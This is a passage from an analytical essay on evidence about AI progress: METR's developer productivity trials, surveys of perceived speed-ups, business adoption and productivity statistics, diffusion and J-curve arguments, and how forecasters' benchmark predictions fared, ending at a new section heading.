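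A common objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools, as only 44% had used Cursor before. The study can't settle whether practice helps, because only two developers had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor. One was faster with AI and the other was slower. At first, only the faster one was known to have that much experience, and the gain for experienced users appeared to be about 25%. The other developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including him brought the average gain to about zero.

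Faulty timekeeping is a less likely explanation. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the times developers reported.

METR explicitly warned against treating the trial as proof that AI doesn't help programmers, though sceptics often cite it that way. It had studied experts working on code they knew intimately, and it thought people starting small projects or working on unfamiliar code might well save a lot of time. Most of the tasks also date from February and March 2025, so newer models were already replacing the ones tested when the results came out that July.

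### The tasks that went missing

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the results were unreliable evidence of AI's effect on productivity.

METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by returning developers by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took. METR still thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but considered the data very weak evidence of how much more.

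The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, or 20% overall. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI saves the most time, the measured saving will be only 5%.

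METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some developers now ran AI agents on one task while working on another, so they found it hard to say how long each had taken.

The missing tasks distorted the estimate more if developers were right about which tasks AI would speed up. The first trial suggests that they were partly right. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the new data, found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. AI would therefore probably have sped up the withheld tasks more than the rest, though perhaps by much less than developers hoped. The most extreme cases, such as the twenty-hour task, never entered the data.

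This type of experiment also gets harder to run as AI improves, because the people who benefit most from AI are the first to stop volunteering. A low estimate could mean that AI helps little or that the people it helps a lot are no longer taking part.

The two trials also show how someone could overestimate AI and then miss its progress. Suppose one of the returning developers believed in early 2025 that AI was saving him 20% of his time, when it was making his tasks take 19% longer. By the end of the year it was saving him 18%, and he judged this correctly. He would say that AI had not improved, or had got slightly worse, even though a task that took him 100 minutes without AI had gone from 119 minutes with it to 82. Early enthusiasm can therefore lead people to claim that AI has plateaued as easily as scepticism can. The example treats both trials' estimates as exact, which their intervals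 don't justify, but the point holds as long as his first belief was too high.

### Asking people directly

Surveys avoid the selection of tasks because respondents don't have to give up AI to take part. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 across three differently worded questions.

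Speed and value differ because people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. By one measure, the researcher now works 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as fast, even if the website has little value. METR thinks the value questions come closer to what matters, but they are harder to answer.

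Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Even linear growth at the 2025–2026 rate would give 2.7 times, so these users reported progress but expected it to slow slightly.

METR had several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the lowest gains in value of any group, though they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents put the gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

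The survey answers can't be reliably corrected with the error from the 2025 trial, because there is no good reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools. The developers in the trial believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI and were really about 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's speed figure by 1.5 would lower it from three times as fast to twice as fast. METR knows of no other study that collected both beliefs and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, so the direct evidence for this misjudgment comes from 16 developers in one spring.

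Indirect evidence supports this. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that positive effects were more common in studies that relied on perceptions than in those that used objective measures or statistical tests. The studies are hard to compare, though, because each typically used only five measures, out of 187 used across all of them.

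Staff impressions are no more reliable as evidence that AI can't do much. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In its review, METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, poorly framed and little evidence either way. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

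### Measurements since

Developers may also correctly notice that they write more code with AI but wrongly infer that they finish much more work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data on about 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised the lines of code written by 30%, but the increase in finished tasks and projects was small enough to be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Code review became the bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

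MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarises a larger estimate by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. In both studies, a programmer could correctly feel much faster at writing code but overestimate how much more software the company was producing. Programmers see even less of what national productivity figures measure.

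These results also matter for estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree. The extra revisions that Chen and Stratton found are a reason to doubt that assumption, though the firms they studied may not resemble Anthropic. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimated that AI doubles coding speed. He treated the 1.04-times speedup from METR's second trial as a rough lower bound and also considered an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, whose answers averaged 4 times.

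METR's November 2026 pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone a model and varying only which one. It can't show whether AI helps at all, but it compares a newer model with an older one, as people do when they say progress has plateaued. A larger version could show whether users notice progress when it happens if people used both models without knowing which was which, then estimated how much faster the second had made them.

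## Why do economic figures move more slowly than test scores?

Anthropic earned about twelve times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Over the same year, American businesses' output per hour of work grew by an unremarkable 2.1%. People use both figures to argue about whether AI is progressing, though neither measures capability.

| Series | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
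| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion (third quarter of 2025) | $17 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | about 18% (late 2025) | 25% (late 2026) |
| The same, with 250 or more employees | about 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) |
| US businesses where AI had not changed total employment | 94.6% (winter 2023–24) | 95.7% (winter 2025–26) |
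| Annual growth in US output per hour | 2.2% (average for the business cycle, to the end of 2025) | 2.1% (year to the third quarter of 2026) |

### Revenue and returns

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, according to the company's filing to sell shares to the public, which Nolan (2026) summarises in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, but growth would have been only about 52% without them, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the slower growth the biggest open question about the company's finances. Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year.

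These sums are still small compared with the economy. Goldman Sachs estimates that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. Four quarters like Anthropic's latest would bring in $68 billion, about 0.2% of GDP. A company's revenue can therefore grow twelvefold in a year without visibly changing any national statistic.

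Constantin reports the AI100 panel's judgement that "AI is not yet paying its way". This could refer to the companies that build AI or to those that buy it.

The judgement is fair for the companies building AI. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing, and it also had $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and stock-based pay, it made a profit. But it has committed to spending about $895 billion, more than thirteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Goldman estimates that companies' AI-related capital spending worldwide will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. Anyone who builds a factory spends money before earning any from it, so the losses so far don't mean the investment has failed.

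There is less evidence on buyers. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, joked in February that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". According to Fortune (2026), he added that there was no sign of it in profit margins or earnings forecasts outside the seven largest technology companies. But AI can produce real savings without raising profits. If it lets every accounting firm prepare a tax return in half the time, competition may push the price down until the firms earn no more than before and their customers get the benefit.

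### Who uses AI, and how much

The official US data on AI adoption come from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. In September 2025, Apollo published a chart of the bureau's data in which AI use among the largest firms had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, updated the chart a year later and found that use among the same group was 40.7%. Much of that increase came from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. The change makes it impossible to tell whether the dip would have lasted, but use among these firms rose by about 10 points between February and October 2026 under the new wording.

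The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The 25% figure probably comes from this version, so small recent changes may be due to the new wording.

Adoption has grown fairly steadily under each of the first two definitions. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, a gain of about 0.5 a year in log-odds. Under the broader question, use rose from about 18% to 25% in a year, a gain of about 0.4. Adoption has sped up in percentage points, from about 3 a year to about 7, but in log-odds it hasn't sped up along with the models.

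The Census Bureau's survey gives small and large businesses equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the bureau's data, found that 18% of businesses used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. Use also varies by industry. In May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% in retail, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

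A business that uses AI may use it very little. Of the adopters in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% used it in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions the survey covers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

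Figures for the whole workforce are similar. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Because most used it rarely, it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That share has probably risen since, but AI could still be doing very little of the work even if most people use it.

### Jobs and output per hour

Most businesses report that AI has had no effect on their employment. In the latest Census Bureau survey, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment over the past six months and 2.0% said it had reduced it. The balance between the two was almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years.

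The clearest change is among young people in jobs exposed to AI. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The timing and occupation are consistent with an effect of AI, but a general fall in technology hiring could have caused some of the decline. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) notes early evidence that AI affects young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Counts of layoffs would miss the slower hiring.

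Those counts also depend on which layoffs companies choose to attribute to AI. Goldman found 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026. US employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, and AI's ability to replace people did not fall thirtyfold in those months. Construction may have seen a larger change, since Goldman estimates that jobs exposed to data-centre building are 319,000 above their normal trend.

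Output per hour is the broadest measure and the hardest to interpret. Someone could find a boom or a slump in it by choosing the right quarter. It grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of only 2.1% over the year between those quarters, so the three quarters in between averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%.

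Early in 2026, several economists thought they saw a productivity boom. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford wrote in February that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". In March, the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output, which raised measured productivity. The economist Alex Imas had argued that gains seen in experiments weren't yet reaching the national figures, but in an update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* he wrote that the revised data showed signs of them.

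Later evidence is less encouraging. Growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was slightly below the average for the business cycle, which began before ChatGPT existed. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the rise in productivity growth in recent years mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect appears small so far.

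We should expect a small effect from so little use. If AI assists 3.5% of working hours and saves a quarter of that time, output per hour rises by about 0.9%. Spread over three years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, too little to identify with confidence in a series that moves by whole percentage points from quarter to quarter.

### Why the effects could come late

According to Soto and colleagues, when a new technology affects the whole economy, its capability usually improves and its costs fall first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only then do productivity and employment change. By this account, current economic figures reflect the effects of earlier models. A company's 2026 results may reflect software it chose in 2025 for a process it designed around a 2024 model.

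Adoption could be the shortest of these delays. AI use among US businesses is 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months ago, and 28.2% expect to be using AI in another six months. Reorganising work around AI may take much longer.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how reorganising can also make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It adopts a new technology and assigns 10 of them to retrain colleagues, clean up data and redesign the work. Output falls to 90 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The 10 workers are building something valuable, but the national accounts mostly don't count it as investment. When they return to production, the new process might let the 100 workers make 120 units. Measured productivity then jumps,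 and the statistics overstate the improvement because they leave out the earlier investment that made it possible. On a chart, the dip and later rise look like a J.

The effect can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after counting the hidden investments that accompanied computers and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. (They used total factor productivity, which compares output with capital as well as labour.)

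The J-curve can be used to explain away any disappointing figure. Slok wrote that there may be one for AI, and also "Maybe not." The explanation would be more convincing if there were evidence that firms were making large investments that the figures miss. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical US firms and found that most adopters rent what they need from AI providers and add little capital of their own. A firm that only buys subscriptions isn't building much that could pay off later. The survey is some evidence against a deep J-curve so far, though it might miss the time staff spend on retraining.

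The steps AI doesn't do limit how much it can speed up a whole job. If AI makes 30% of a job ten times faster, that part shrinks to 3% of the original time and the other 70% stays the same, so the whole job takes 73% of the original time. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the job takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of the original time.

Suppose the next model does its 30% a hundred times faster instead of ten. The job now takes 70.3% of the original time, so the worker gets less than 4% more done than with the previous model. It helps much more to extend AI to other steps:

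| Share of the job done ten times faster | Time for the whole job | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 30% | 73% | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 46% | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 19% | 5.3 times |
| All | 10% | 10 times |

The gains in the last column get larger as the part left to humans shrinks. Economic effects could therefore stay modest for years while AI takes over one step after another, then grow quickly when few steps are left, so small effects now don't necessarily predict small effects later. But the last steps may also be the hardest, such as those that need judgment, a signature or physical work, and the quick growth might then not come for a long time.

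The same limit applies between jobs. Chen and Stratton's finding that code review became the bottleneck in software firms is an example.

GDP counts what people pay for, so a free chatbot that explains a medical letter adds almost nothing to it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites an argument by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that standard national accounts may understate AI's contribution. Falling prices can also make output look smaller than it is. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts and halves its fee. If statisticians infer output from revenue and miss the price cut, the firm appears to produce half as much, although its clients get the same contracts.

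The value that GDP misses is probably limited. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI tools are worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, or about half a percent of GDP, with most of that value coming from free tools. Counting all of it would matter for estimates of AI's benefits, but it would not turn ordinary productivity growth into a boom.

### Slow diffusion or weaker abilities

These delays are central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. They use "normal" to put AI in the same class as technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing better methods, building useful products, adopting those products, and making the wider changes that let an economy benefit from them. Each stage moves at its own speed, so faster progress in methods need not speed up the rest. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit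 fully from electricity because replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The gains came after owners redesigned the whole factory around many small motors.

Under this reading, benchmark scores can rise at any speed without contradicting the economic data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. They therefore predict that over the next few years adoption will deepen gradually, firms that reorganise will gain more than those that only buy subscriptions, and national productivity will respond slowly even if models keep improving quickly. A jump of several percentage points in productivity growth by 2029 would be strong evidence against their predictions.

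Sceptics offer a simpler explanation, that the effects are missing because models are less useful at real work than their scores suggest. Daron Acemoglu made a related argument in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes him as saying that, given the kinds of task AI can perform, it is "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it worth using for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4%, he estimated that total factor productivity would rise by 0.66% over the decade (4.6% × 14.4%).

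Acemoglu's method is sound as long as AI only makes existing tasks cheaper, but his result depends on estimates based on 2023 AI models. If firms used AI for all of the 20% of tasks he counted as within its reach, with the same saving per task, the gain would be 2.9%. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that later models can also do tasks outside that 20%. His calculation also leaves out most of the value of new products and discoveries.

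If the sceptics are right, growth in AI revenue should keep falling and eventually stop as customers check what they got for their money. Use would stay shallow, and even firms that had reorganised would show little benefit. Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence against the sceptics so far, because customers who found the models useless would be unlikely to spend twelve times as much a year later. This evidence isn't conclusive, since buyers can be wrong about what they gain, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Baslandze and colleagues found the same pattern among executives, who perceived larger productivity gains than were measured.

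Both explanations are probably partly right. Shallow use and unautomated steps would keep the economic effects small even if the models were as good as their scores suggest. But use is shallow and people still do those steps partly because the models are unreliable and have poor judgment, so some of what looks like slow diffusion comes from the models' weaknesses. The two explanations differ most in what they predict for firms that have already spent time reorganising. If those firms gain no more than the rest, slow diffusion is a poor explanation of their results.

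The national figures will take longer to support one side over the other. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year and could fit either reading. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the sectors most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in the least exposed, such as construction. It has, but the gap has been fairly steady over time and may have causes unrelated to AI. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the gap should slowly widen, while sceptics should expect it to stay about the same.

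## Who has forecast AI progress well, and which way did the others err?

Predictions about productivity will take years to check, but since 2021 several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress and compared them with what happened. A forecast that the best score on a test will be 12.7% next June is easier to check than a claim that AI is slowing down, which people can defend after almost any result. Forecasts of test scores were mostly too low, while forecasts of economic and social effects missed in both directions.

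### A mathematics test in 2021

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a website where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, and each question carried $5,000 in prizes. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released. The best score on it at the time was 6.9%. Steinhardt gave the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

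| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to mislead | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

On MATH, the forecasters expected a gain of 0.7 in log-odds, but the actual gain was 2.6. They had given almost no probability to scores as high as the ones models reached on MATH and MMLU. They were too optimistic only about the altered images.

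The Hypermind forecasters' error is partly excusable, because the software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities and Google published the MATH result on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI. The group gave a 75% chance that the best score would still be below about 50% in 2026. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had also entered the contest. He told Steinhardt in a reply that his own MATH forecast was "quite poor" and that better software would probably not have fixed it.

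Steinhardt suspected that the typical AI researcher would have done even worse. Nobody had asked them, so his evidence was thin. He had found the contest's forecast of over 50% by 2025 surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He then registered his own forecasts for the following year and compared them with other people's in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023).

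One reader of his first review suggested that the forecasters had overlooked how new MATH was. Hardly anybody had tried it when they made their predictions, and a low score on a new test is weak evidence that the test will stay hard. For example, the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

### Superforecasters and specialists

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the risks to humanity could change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that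 each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes weren't independent, because language models improved in all four areas for much the same reasons. Multiplying each group's four probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, therefore exaggerates how badly they did. It is fairer to say that each group made one large mistake and that the superforecasters' was larger.

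The same superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters apparently expected less change than experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

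Neither group's members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the trend either. This result is humbling for forecasters, but it is weak evidence about AI in particular, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. "No change" is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have been a terrible forecast for MATH.

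### The expert panel

The institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in June 2025. The institute regularly asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for forecasts, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same answers, despite economists' reputation for doubting AI and company staff's reputation for overrating it. Only 7.8% of comparisons between these groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts did disagree, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

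Some of the panel's forecasts soon proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The error sounds much less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15, so the experts had forecast about two correct solutions for 2026 and GPT-5.2 produced five.

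The forecast of time horizons is a better test. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was close to the other two.

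The experts' forecast that the record would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to the seven months METR had measured for the whole period since 2019. At the faster rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, the record would have reached 5.8 hours by then. The experts seem to have used, knowingly or not, an out-of-date trend. Exponential growth bias is not the obvious explanation, because they were forecasting steady exponential growth.

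The institute misreported one of the panel's most quoted results, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows why the difference matters.

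Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if it isn't. Her best answer is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. Someone who thought rapid progress impossible but expected a third of the panel to choose it anyway would give almost the same answer. We therefore can't infer anyone's probability of rapid progress from their answer. Some panellists, including at least one superforecaster, also misread the question.

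The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that a vote in 2030 can be counted, whereas nobody can score an opinion about whether progress was "rapid". That aim is reasonable, and the mistake affected one question out of 18. But that question came closest to asking how fast AI would improve overall, so the panel's first year produced no clear forecast of overall progress.

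### A famous proof, expected in 2054

Forecasters did worst on research mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, and a foundation offers a million dollars for each. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

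A median of 2054 leaves room for an earlier date. If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, it implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Their answers to such questions also cover a very wide range, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting that range instead of a single year. For the automation of all tasks or occupations, it suggests reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

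Even on this generous reading, the researchers gave very low odds to something that took less than two years, as did nearly everyone else. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. The expert panel's median was 60% by 2040, even counting proofs in which AI only gave substantial help. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who got it right, with a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

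### Expecting fast progress and still guessing low

Todd's article, published in October 2026, scores 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had done better but were still too low, and that only company leaders had been too optimistic, and then only slightly. He also scored himself. In August 2025 he had joined the expert panel, where he made five formal forecasts that he could grade:

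| Quantity | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | about 3 hours in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of the frontier companies, at an annual rate | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | perhaps lower |

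Todd counts the last three as within his range of uncertainty and the first two as much too low. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty. He also made the mistake of overlooking how large a small rise from a low score is in log-odds. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

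Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had a stronger record than Todd but made a similar error. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent trend was faster. In February Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. She then raised her guess to over 100 hours in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

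The revision was large for a response to one very noisy measurement, but Cotra had other grounds for it, including agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, each of which would take people weeks or months. She also doubted that METR could make enough long tasks to measure such a horizon, so her new forecast may never get a proper test.

In August she checked ten other predictions for 2026, about games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. She had given five an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and the other five a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counts a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the completion of a Pokémon game as clear successes, and a simple visual novel as a probable one. A publishable mathematics paper, which she had given 20%, had arrived "in spirit". The prediction that an AI would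 organise a wedding had not yet come true.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but the number reached supports this only weakly. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes over the year, so at a steady rate about three should have come by mid-August, and three or four had. Much of her impression comes from mathematics, where progress was far ahead of schedule, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

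Some forecasters did get the test scores right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the survey forecasts of 421 people, most of them readers of the website AI Digest, and Cotra came third. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so one might have expected them to overestimate progress.

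| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. Timing helped the forecasters somewhat, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's 24% on FrontierMath had already beaten the median forecast of those who answered before the announcement. Later respondents raised the median considerably. Still, a rise from 24% to 40% in a year was not certain, and this group forecast 2025 scores much better than the tournament's participants had forecast those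 of earlier years.

### Forecasts that were too high

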